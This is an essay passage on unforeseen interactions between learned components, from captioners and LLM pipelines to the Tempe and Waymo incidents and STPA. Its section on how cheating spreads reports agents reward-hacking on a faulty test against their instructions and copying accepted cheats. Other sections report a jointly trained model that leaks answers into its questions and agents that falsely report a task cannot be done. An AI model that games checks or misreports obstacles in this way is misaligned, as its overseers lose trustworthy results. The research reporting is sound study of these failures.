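The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. Some corrections also made captions worse. For one image of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. After workers removed that word, the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses a low probability and generated a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the activities in the detector's lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions slightly, to 57.1%. Correcting only the objects raised it to 69.1%, more than correcting both did.

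Averaged over all the images, though, the components were less entangled than these examples suggest. The three corrections added 10.2, 1.5 and 15.8 percentage points when made separately, a total of 27.5, and 29.1 points when made together. Adding up the separate gains would therefore have given a good forecast of the system's average gain, but not of the result for the teddy bear. A good average forecast may be enough for a captioner, but not for a component on which somebody's safety depends.

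Both experiments are dated, and a current model can caption an image without any such pipeline. But developers now build pipelines out of language models, which raise the same questions.

### Pipelines of language models

In retrieval-augmented generation, a common design, a search component finds passages in a collection of documents and a language model uses them to answer questions. Better search does not always produce better answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs on a small device. Two changes made its search results much more precise, but answer quality stayed flat. On one set of questions, the small language model did best with no passages.

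Search can also make errors that are especially hard for the next component to handle. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how often irrelevant passages led a language model to attempt an answer when it should have declined. Irrelevant passages from stronger search systems misled the model more, and when another component re-ranked the passages, the irrelevant ones near the top were more misleading still. A passage that a good search system wrongly selects probably looks relevant, so it's more likely to mislead the language model too. This resembles Wu and colleagues' case of two models that agree too much. Better search also finds more of the right passages, so these results don't mean that it makes answers worse overall.

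Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, came closest to repeating the captioning experiment. They studied a shop's customer-service agent in which one module rewrites the customer's request, a second plans the steps, a third (the router) chooses which software tool to use, and a fourth writes the reply. To find the weakest module, they replaced each one's output with that of a stronger model and reran the rest. Replacing the router's output helped most. They then tried to improve the router by adding five examples of corrected mistakes to its instructions, and tested the change with three language models. A combined failure score, where higher is worse, rose by 0.24 with GPT-4o mini and by 0.68 with Qwen3-32B, and hardly changed with Llama 4 Scout.

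They attribute the harm to later modules adapting to the characteristic errors of earlier ones, so that correcting those errors makes the later modules perform worse. They acknowledge that they have not established this, and some of their own results count against it. When they replaced the router's choices with correct ones, the failure score fell by about 2 with GPT-4o mini. If the last module had depended on the router's errors, correct choices should have raised it. The examples may instead have made the router itself worse. With Qwen3-32B, where the harm was greatest, the corrections came from another model's mistakes. Rewriting the router's instructions or upgrading its model had almost no effect.

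In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured a simpler cause of errors, ordinary coupling through a message that carried too little information. They had language models solve mathematics problems in stages, with each stage receiving only the previous stage's message. One model, Gemma 3 12B, solved 15% of the problems this way, 55.5% when every stage could also read the original problem, and 79.5% in a single step. Much of the loss arose because an early stage listed the numbers in the problem but not how they were related. In a three-stage version, adding one phrase that told this stage to include the relationships reduced the loss from 36.5 percentage points to 7.

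But the experiment also produced a result that would have been hard to deduce from the stages. When only one message in the chain lost information, showing the problem again to the stage after the loss helped all seven models tested. On one of the two sets of problems, showing it to the stage before the loss made all seven less accurate than with no repair, by between 0.5 and 7 points, even though that stage had received more information. On the other set, this happened with only three models. The models were fairly small, with at most 24 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive.

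Adding whole components can also make a system perform worse. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B with different combinations of five components. The agent scored 0.233 out of 1 on a question-answering test with only its tool-use component, and 0.177 with all five.

### When the model underneath changes

Companies that build on a commercial language model depend on a component that somebody else updates. They may write their instructions to the model, called prompts, by hand, but they refine them by trial and error against one version. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that the prompts in Tursio, a search product for businesses, passed every test with GPT-4-32k but only 98% and 97.3% of them with two newer models. The interface had not changed and the newer models were generally more capable, but the prompts had been tuned to the old model's behaviour.

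Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, measured such changes in three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They gave each model 900 test questions, 50 times each, to tell real changes from random variation. They counted a question as reliably worse only if the drop was statistically significant and the success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score for following instructions rose by 1.9 points, but GPT-5.5 was reliably worse on 8.3% of the instruction-following questions and reliably better on 11.3%.

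In the next update, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points when the marking ignored superficial differences in format. A program in a pipeline that expects its input in an exact format could fail after such an update, even though a person reading the answers might notice no decline. Xu and Wu tested single models rather than pipelines, and deliberately chose tests on which the models still made mistakes, so the rates would probably be lower on easier work.

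The amount of disruption also depends on how a system uses the model. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) studied language models that judge whether a search result is relevant. GPT-5 mini got wrong 28% of the judgements that GPT-4o mini had got right with one prompt, and 11.5% with another. A supplier that tests its new model with one customer's prompt therefore learns little about how it will perform for another customer. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for warning signs of such losses and found none that works in every case.

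### The Tempe crash

The interactions in these experiments cost only test points. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Its records show why:

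| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
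| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a typical goal for its type, such as staying in the lane if it was a vehicle. Each time the classification of the woman crossing the road changed, the software treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions, so it kept losing the evidence that she was moving steadily across.

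By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within its braking limits. As its designers intended, the software then did not brake for one second, so that it could check that the danger was real and the human operator could take over. The operator had been looking down, and phone records show that a television programme was streaming. After that second, the software still did not brake hard, because the designers allowed hard automatic braking only if it could prevent a collision entirely. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. If the car had braked at the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared from the moment the software recognised the emergency, and the brakes had acted at once, it would have hit her at less than 20 miles an hour.

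The unstable classifications probably came from machine learning. The NTSB does not say in its description of the software which components were learned, but developers generally use learned components to classify objects. The rest came from ordinary design choices. People decided that the software should discard an object's history when its label changed, that it should not expect pedestrians to cross away from a crosswalk, and that it should have the one-second delay. An engineer could have found each of these rules by reading the design and asked what would happen if the labels kept changing.

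The rule about discarding history worked only if the classifier's labels stayed fairly stable. Measuring accuracy on single images would not test that assumption, because a classifier that is right 90% of the time could make all its mistakes on a few objects or switch labels briefly on nearly every object. Only the second pattern would keep erasing the histories. The classifier, which may have been a learned component, and the rule together caused harm that neither would necessarily have caused alone. The software would have had a much better chance of predicting her path if the labels had been stable or the rule had kept her earlier positions.

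The one-second delay is closer to entanglement. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise have made the car brake violently for no reason. The designers had adapted one part of the system by hand to the errors of another, much as the brake controller adapted to a biased estimator, and the delay did harm when the system detected a hazard correctly.

An interaction that the engineers did foresee also played a part. The Volvo came with its own emergency braking system, but its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's, and its brakes had no mechanism for prioritizing commands from two systems. Uber avoided these conflicts by turning off Volvo's system whenever its own software was driving, which also removed a layer of protection. In Volvo's simulations, the factory system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movements and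 cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run, removed the delay, and made its software keep an object's earlier positions when the label changed. In Uber's simulation, a later version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. That version also classified the woman correctly as a pedestrian, so the simulation cannot show how much each change contributed.

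The crash is therefore strong evidence that interactions between components matter, but only limited evidence that learning makes those interactions harder to foresee. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and its operator training already included pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

### Training the whole pipeline end to end

A natural objection is that entanglement comes from training components separately. Developers can instead train the whole pipeline end to end, working backwards from the error in the final output to adjust all the components together.

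Joint training would solve the distance problem because the estimator and the controller would change at the same time, so the controller would never be left correcting a bias that no longer existed. The estimator might still read 55 metres for 50, but that would be harmless as long as nobody used it without its controller. Joint training could also have helped with car detection in the KITTI experiment, because the disparity estimator would have learned to be accurate at the distances where the cars were.

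Wu and colleagues give several reasons why developers often cannot train components jointly. A cloud provider may own one of the components and not allow changes to it. The training data may be in different data centres, and some types of component do not support backpropagation. Some components need retraining every few hours, while others are too expensive to retrain that often. Where one component serves hundreds of others, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each one. Even when joint training is possible, Wu and colleagues call it "not a panacea", because two downstream tasks may need different outputs from the same upstream component, as the car and pedestrian detectors might.

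Joint training can also make components more dependent on one another. Cao, Srinivasan and Bakker (2026), in *Do Modules Stay in Their Lane?*, trained two pipelines of language models, rewarding them only for correct final answers. In one, a larger model was supposed to split a question into simpler ones for a much smaller model to answer. Accuracy rose, but the larger model increasingly put the answer into its questions, so the smaller one only had to copy it. The share of questions containing the answer rose from 14% to 60%. When the training also penalised the larger model for departing from its role, 86% of the gain in accuracy disappeared.

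In the other pipeline, a model was supposed to answer from passages that a search component had found. The researchers tested it by swapping in passages that implied the opposite answer. The model followed the passage 86% of the time before the training but only 54% afterwards, hardly more than chance, because it had learned to rely on its memory. Its accuracy had nevertheless gone up. If someone later updated the documents, many of the answers would not change.

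The models in these experiments were small, and Cao and colleagues deliberately made one of them weak, which encouraged the other to take over the weak model's job. Their pipelines became more accurate, which is all that matters for some uses. But the components' outputs no longer meant what they were designed to mean, so an engineer could not safely replace or test one component alone.

Tesla and the British company Wayve have both described their driving software as end to end. Such a system may have no separate classifier whose changing labels can erase an object's history, so the particular failure in Tempe might not occur. But investigators may also have less to examine. In Tempe, they could compare each label with the predicted path that followed from it and identify the rule that connected them. A single network need not produce labels or predicted paths, although developers can train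 it to report them.

An end-to-end system also has to change as a whole, so any part of its behaviour may shift when its maker retrains it. In the language model updates that Xu and Wu studied, each new version was reliably worse at some things its predecessor did well. A language model is also one large network with no hand-made boundaries inside, so an end-to-end driving system may regress in a similar way. Driving differs from answering questions in many ways, though, and road tests of successive driving systems would be better evidence.

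Joint training is also limited to components that one owner controls. A carmaker can train its own cameras, planner and brakes together, but it can't adjust the cruise control of the car ahead, which belongs to someone else and runs a competitor's software.

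## Learned components under separate owners

A carmaker cannot retrain a competitor's car that is driving ahead of its own, and usually cannot test with it either. Its engineers can rent a few competitors' cars, as the researchers who road-tested cruise control did, but the results hold only until a competitor releases new software. Premise 4 of the argument is that independent owners make interactions harder to predict, in addition to the difficulties that learned components cause within one company.

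### What separate ownership takes away

Within one company, the team that retrains a detector can run it with the planner before releasing it. Different companies generally have no shared test set, and often nobody is responsible for building one. According to SEBoK, there may be no money or authority to test a whole system of systems, the owners release new versions on different schedules, and a full test after every change would cost too much. Some systems of systems go untested because nobody has noticed they exist, and SEBoK reports that some engineers call these "accidental". Two navigation apps that advise drivers on the same road are an example, since each company may think of the other only as a competitor.

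An owner can also change or withdraw a component that others depend on. After Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, Kim, Gu and colleagues had to leave it out of two of the six tests in the revised version of their study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). An update that keeps the same interface may be less obvious than a withdrawal, but each of the OpenAI updates that Xu and Wu measured made the model reliably worse on some questions. Customers may not know which updates to watch for. Assaad and Williams (2026) point out in *Technology and tactics*, an article on military decision support, that it may be hard to tell which components an AI system includes.

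The owners' goals differ too. Each navigation company wants short journeys for its own users, and nobody pays either company to reduce the total delay on the road. The apps also affect each other through the traffic, because each company trains its app on delays that the other's advice helped cause.

### Feedback through retraining

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a customer may default on a loan and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They also mention traffic forecasts, which can have the opposite effect. If an app forecasts a jam, some drivers avoid the road and the jam is smaller.

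Developers normally assume that a model's training data come from a source that the model does not affect. With performative predictions, the data depend on the parameters $\theta$ of the model in use. Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results when people act on that model's predictions. Each retraining then chooses the parameters that would have had the smallest average error $\ell$ on data produced under the previous ones:

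$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A model is stable if retraining it returns the same parameters. A stable model is the best one for the data it helps produce, but the result need not be good for anyone. For example, a bank could reach a stable model that correctly predicts defaults caused by the bank's own interest rates.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

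$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data can shift per unit of change in the parameters. The least curvature of the error function is $\gamma$, so a high $\gamma$ means that the error rises steeply on either side of the best parameters. The constant $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the error function can change as the parameters or the data change. When $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which is less than 1. They also proved that retraining can fail to converge once $\varepsilon$ reaches $\gamma/\beta$, so the condition cannot be relaxed in general.

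For a forecast of one number, scored by its squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so the condition becomes $\varepsilon < 1$. This means a change in the forecast must change the outcome by a smaller amount.

Sudden decisions break this condition. If an app sends all its users to another road as soon as its forecast reaches a certain level, a tiny change in the forecast can empty the original road. In a minimal example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise, so no forecast is stable and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

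### Two route apps on one road

Suppose two companies' apps forecast the delay on the same road. If both forecast no delay, so many drivers take the road that the delay is 10 minutes. For each minute of delay that an app forecasts, enough of its users go another way to cut the real delay by 0.6 minutes. If the forecasts are $a$ and $b$, then

$$\text{delay}=10-0.6a-0.6b$$

Each app retrains on the delay it has just observed and uses that delay as its next forecast. With only one app, the forecast is stable when $a=10-0.6a$, which gives 6.25 minutes. The table starts from a forecast of 5 minutes. In the last column, the apps take turns retraining, and each figure is the forecast of the app that has just retrained.

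| Retraining | One app alone | Two apps in step | Two apps taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 6.52 | 3.76 | 4.84 |
| 4 | 6.09 | 5.49 | 4.34 |
| Long run | Settles at 6.25 | Swings ever wider | Settles at about 4.55 |

Each app has an $\varepsilon$ of 0.6 and would pass a test on a road where the other has no users. When both retrain at the same time, they act like a single app with an $\varepsilon$ of 1.2, and each retraining multiplies the error by 1.2. The cruise controls had the same problem, since a line of cars was unstable even though each car was stable behind a steady leader.

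Neither company could easily find the cause in its own records. Because the two forecasts are always equal, an engineer at either company would see the delay fall by 1.2 minutes for each extra minute of forecast, and would conclude that the company's app had twice its real influence.

Retraining on alternate nights would fix the problem, but competitors have little reason to coordinate their schedules. Each app could also retrain more cautiously, for example by moving its forecast only halfway to the observed delay. The two apps' forecasts then run 5, 4.5, 4.55 and settle almost at once. But whether this works depends on how many apps there are. With five apps, each with the same influence on its own users, the forecasts would swing by a constant amount forever, and with six the swings would grow.

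Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved a similar result for a more general model in which several predictors influence the same outcome. Their outcome equation has the same form as the one for the two apps, but their predictors use many inputs and update by a different rule. If the predictors' influence is fixed, small enough updates always lead to a stable point. But for any fixed update size, a large enough total influence can produce chaos, in which tiny initial differences grow until nobody can predict the outcome.

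The two-app example is much simpler than real traffic. The numbers are invented, and the formula breaks down in the thirteenth round, when it gives a delay below zero. Real apps use live readings and long histories, which dampen swings, and traffic varies for many other reasons. The example also assumes that the second app brings additional users. If it instead took half of the first app's users, the apps' combined influence would stay at 0.6 and the forecasts would settle. A single app with all the users would produce equally large swings, but its owner could fix the problem without anyone else's agreement.

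The example doesn't require machine learning either. A hand-written rule that predicts today's delay will equal yesterday's would produce the same numbers. Learning makes such loops more common, because developers routinely retrain models on whatever data comes in. It can also make them harder to spot, since the link between the forecast and yesterday's delay isn't written anywhere in the code.

### Different suppliers, similar mistakes

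Separate owners may use different components, so that one keeps working when another fails. The amount of protection depends on how different the components are. Many companies build on the same few language models, and even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had been picking wrong options at random. Among 349 models on another set of questions, the rate was 42%, compared with about 13% for random picks.

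Suppose a company puts every question to two models and asks a person to decide when their answers differ. If the models' wrong answers were random, this check would catch two thirds of the cases in which both were wrong. If their wrong answers match in 60% of those cases, it catches only 40%.

Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models also agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies. For example, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, so a customer who bought one to check the other would have gained very little. Kim, Garg and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

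Some of this agreement may have ordinary causes. One wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, and if the answer key contains a mistake, accurate models will agree on an answer marked wrong. The figures measure only how similar two models' answers are when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong.

The researchers also simulated employers who use language models to choose applicants for the same job. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. With 20 employers, each using a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If each employer had picked a quarter of the applicants at random, the share would have been $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. The models therefore agreed with one another, but they were not necessarily wrong. Twenty perfect judges would all have picked the same quarter and left 75% of applicants without an interview.

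*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. Some of the events may have been in the models' training data, which complicates the result. Each error is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Two forecasters who said 50% every time would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, just because neither could foresee the events. The high correlations do not show how much of the error comes from similar training.

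Shared components can cause joint failures even when they are not learned. A fault in a common operating system, for example, can stop many companies at once. But a company can usually find the software libraries it shares with a supplier by comparing lists of what their products contain, and such lists do not show that two models were trained on much the same web pages.

### Groups of AI agents

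An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing an action, such as a web search, reading the result and then choosing the next action. Researchers can run many agents together repeatedly under controlled conditions, which they cannot do with power grids or airlines.

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of group on six sets of tasks, giving both the same computing limit. In "independent" groups, agents worked separately and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. The other three kinds had a lead agent, discussion among the agents, or both. On financial analysis, groups with a lead agent averaged 0.631 out of 1, compared with 0.349 for single agents. On crafting objects in the game Minecraft, single agents scored 0.568 and independent groups 0.170. Across all the tasks, groups did 0.3% worse on average than single agents.

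The financial tasks divided into parts, such as news and company filings, that agents could study at the same time. Crafting an object often took three steps in a fixed order. Groups wasted effort by assigning one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

The team then fitted a formula to predict the scores. It explained about 37% of the variation in combinations held back from the fitting, while a simpler formula that used only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explained 36%. Measuring how the agents interacted therefore added little to predictions of the score, but it was more useful for choosing a design. The full formula identified the best arrangement for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 54% for a formula based on ability alone.

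The study also reports that independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and groups with a lead agent by only 4.4. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, based on the agents' logs. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3, and the amplification figures did not significantly improve the predictions.

Cemri and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied how groups of agents fail. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), they collected 1,642 records from seven software frameworks and sorted them into 14 kinds of failure under three headings. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) gives examples of each. Some failures came from the system's design, such as the lack of a rule for when to stop. Others arose between agents, as when one ignored another's input, and the rest came from poor checking of results. According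 to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because even a group of capable members can fail if it is badly organised. A catalogue of failures supports that view only in part, because it shows where groups go wrong but not how many of the failures a more capable model would have avoided.

### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether agents pick up bad behaviour from one another, in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report a task they could not complete. Those that tailored their code anyway were reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw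 in how a task is scored.

Only 7% of agents working alone cheated. When a shared record showed that a teammate had cheated and that the system had accepted the result, 94% did. The teammate's example accounts for only part of this difference, because agents in teams also read a sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. That sentence by itself led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat. In a later experiment that included the sentence in every condition, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised the rate from 44% to 96%.

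In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that any cheat in the record shows them a method that works. The second explanation fits this experiment better because the reviewer rejected almost every cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In the next round 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Where honest agents posted warnings, the figure was 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for other agents. But on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

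These results are strong evidence that testing an agent alone can poorly predict how it will behave in a group. The agents influenced one another without any retraining, through a file they could all read. But each network consisted of copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna, and shared weaknesses make it easier for cheats to spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A network of different companies' models might therefore stop some cheats from spreading, but Vaid did not test one.

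### Agents that work for different parties

Most of these groups are not systems of systems by Maier's test. Many of the agents could do useful work alone, but one experimenter chose the models, wrote the instructions and set a common goal, so nobody ran an individual agent for their own purposes.

In *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) ran agents that acted for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had private documents, tools and instructions, and could reach the others only by sending messages. The parties' interests agreed in some scenarios and conflicted in others. The team identified 20 kinds of failure from more than 2,500 runs.

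No agent in any of the runs went back to a source to check another agent's factual claim. One agent said it could not access the web because its browser tool was switched off, although it could have fetched pages with another program. When a claim like that went unchallenged, the whole group accepted it and stopped trying. In some scenarios only one agent could reach the web, so the others could not have checked for themselves, but they could have asked that agent to try again.

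Agents also often failed to ask for what they needed. They contacted one another mainly when the task's wording mentioned that another agent held a document. In one legal case, the lead agent reported that an expert's report had not been provided, but it had never contacted the agent that had the report. Other agents left out a condition, such as a price limit, when they passed work on, or filed records that contradicted the other side's. The overall score could hide such failures, so Shekkizhar and colleagues recommend judging each agent by how well it served the party it worked for.

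Even here the separate parties existed only as instructions the researchers wrote, so none of them could replace an agent halfway through or leave for a competitor. The researchers told honest mistakes from deception by reading every agent's logs, but a real buyer cannot read the seller's. The experiments capture private information and conflicting goals fairly well, but they leave out independent updates, which are central to premise 4. Real owners might make matters worse by changing their agents without notice, or better by learning which partners to distrust.

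### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled hundreds of traffic signals, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that up to 130,000 PG&E customers lost power. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis in the city stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

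Several independently run systems interacted in those streets. PG&E powered the traffic signals, and Waymo's cars depended on the signals and on Waymo's remote staff. Human drivers, police and fire crews used the same junctions.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. A car may request confirmation from remote staff that its choice is safe. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and some cars added to the congestion while they waited for answers. Waymo then paused the service and had the cars park so it could return them to their depots in waves.

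Suppose cars reach dark traffic signals 30 times a minute and ask for help one time in five, or six times a minute. If staff can answer five requests a minute, the queue grows by one car a minute. After an hour, 60 cars are waiting and a new request takes 12 minutes to be answered. In a power cut a tenth the size, staff would receive one request every 100 seconds and could answer nearly all of them immediately. Waymo said the procedure had worked in smaller outages. It dated from the company's early operations, and Waymo was now adapting it to a larger fleet.

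Waymo blames the gridlock mainly on the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals. The city's Department of Emergency Management had advised residents to stay at home, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that hundreds of police and fire crews went out to direct traffic. Hoodline (2025) reports that city officials sharply criticised the stalled cars. Waymo's account gives the number of signals its cars crossed but not how many cars got stuck or for how long, so it is hard to judge how much the stuck cars added to the congestion.

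A fleet with entirely hand-written software would have stalled in the same way with the same procedure and number of staff. Waymo had decided that cars should request help when their software was uncertain, and the backlog arose because one event made many identical cars request it at the same time. Human taxi drivers would also have slowed down at dark junctions, but they would not all have had to wait for the same office to answer.

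Learning may have affected how often the cars sent requests to staff. Waymo does not say whether a written rule or a learned component determined when a car sent one. Engineers could have used a written rule and a map of the traffic signals to estimate the number of requests in a city-wide power cut, but for a learned component they would have needed recordings or simulations of crowded junctions without working lights. Either way, a simple calculation with a pessimistic guess at the request rate could have shown the company that a large outage might overwhelm its staff.

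Waymo responded with an update that gives every car information about regional power cuts, so that the cars can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Because Waymo alone owns the fleet, it could make this change everywhere without negotiating with anyone. But the update also changes how the cars behave around other drivers and the police at those junctions, and a simulation can only approximate how those people will react in the next large power cut.

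## Methods for finding undesired interactions in advance

Waymo could have foreseen its backlog with a simple calculation, but someone first had to think of the question. Engineers have several systematic methods for finding undesired interactions before a system goes into service. With all of these methods, they have to deal with an enormous number of possible interactions, even in a system with one owner.

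### Counting the possible interactions

*A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports 28 learned models in the source code of Apollo 5.0, a version of Baidu's driving system. That is ten more than Kästner and colleagues mention. These models form 378 pairs, 3,276 groups of three, and $2^{28}$, or 268,435,456, subsets in total. Checking every subset for one minute each would take about 510 years.

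The models in most of these subsets cannot interact in undesired ways, because they never work together. For example, Apollo has four models for detecting obstacles in camera images, but developers select only one in a configuration file. This rule alone eliminates 69% of the subsets. Apollo also uses different models to predict a vehicle's path on an open lane and at a junction.

Identifying which of the remaining subsets matter is harder. By tracing the code, Peng and colleagues found three ways in which the models feed one another. One model may use another's whole output, as when the traffic light detector passes its boxes to a model that reads the colour. A model may also use several outputs together, such as another car's past movements and the lane lines. Finally, one model's output may correct another's. Apollo uses the detected lane lines to calibrate the camera, then uses that calibration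 to adjust the positions of obstacles, so worn lane markings could shift the estimated position of a pedestrian. Someone with only a list of the models and their tasks would probably not think to check the lane and obstacle models together.

Models can also affect one another without exchanging data. Several of Apollo's models depend on the same detailed map, so an outdated map could cause errors in all of them at once. Every model that influences how the car drives also influences what its cameras record next. A more general limit, Ferris points out, is that engineers cannot know whether they know all the relevant factors.

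Any list of the pairs that matter also goes out of date as components change. According to *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of driving systems, version 9.0 of the Apollo driving system finds obstacles in laser scans with a network adapted from CenterPoint. Version 5.0 used a different design.

### Inspecting pairs

The most direct method is to examine the components in pairs and ask how each could disrupt the other. This is feasible for 378 pairs, and it works well if engineers can read the components' rules. Most pairs of the eight telephone features that Griffeth examined had at least one documented interaction.

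Apollo's traffic light software shows what inspection can and cannot do with learned components. A model gives each possible colour a probability, and ordinary code accepts the most probable colour only if its probability is above 0.5. Otherwise the code treats the colour as unknown. Suppose that, for the same red light, the model gives red a probability of 0.6 before retraining and 0.45 afterwards, and red is still the most probable colour. An accuracy test would count both answers as correct, but Apollo would now treat the light as unknown. Other code can then substitute the colour it recorded a moment earlier, which could be wrong if the light has just changed.

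An engineer who reads the code can find the threshold and ask what would happen if the probabilities fell. But the code does not show what probabilities the next version of the model will produce, so somebody has to run the model to find out. Engineers can often tell whether an undesired interaction will occur by inspecting hand-written rules, but inspecting a learned component tends to show them only what to test.

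Inspecting pairs of components also misses interactions that need three. Suppose program A locks record 1 and then record 2, B locks 2 and then 3, and C locks 3 and then 1. Any two of these programs can run together safely, but running all three can cause a deadlock.

### Looking for unsafe commands

Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control, because an accident can happen without any part failing if a controller issues the wrong command for the situation. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) describes five steps: analysts list the accidents they want to prevent, diagram who controls what and what feedback comes back, look for unsafe commands, work out how each one could come about, and derive safety requirements from the results.

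STPA divides unsafe control actions into four kinds. For automatic emergency braking, they could include these:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The car does not brake for a pedestrian. |
| The controller gives a command that creates a hazard | The car brakes hard for a harmless plastic bag, and the car behind hits it. |
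| The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The car brakes one second after the software recognises the danger. |
| The command stops too soon or lasts too long | The car releases the brakes when a pedestrian's label changes to "unknown object". |

Uber's one-second delay in Tempe belongs in the third row, and the false alarms that led to it belong in the second. Designers who analysed both rows would have had to consider the two dangers together, though they might still have accepted the delay.

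STPA is well suited to learned components because it does not require a specification of what goes on inside a component. Analysts can ask, for example, what would happen if a detector gave no output or gave it late. Qi and colleagues found 31 studies that had applied STPA to systems with learned components, most often road vehicles. All 31 produced safety requirements, but only four also produced test cases.

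They also found two gaps. In 29 of the studies, the diagram covered only the system in operation. If a detector misses wheelchairs because few appeared in its training images, such a diagram can show that a missed detection is dangerous but not that the training data caused it. Every study also treated a learned component as a single block. Qi and colleagues propose an extension, DeepSTPA, that adds data collection, training and the layers inside a model to the diagram. They compare it with ordinary STPA mainly by how much more the diagram covers. A fuller diagram lets analysts consider more possible causes, but this comparison does not show that they find more real ones.

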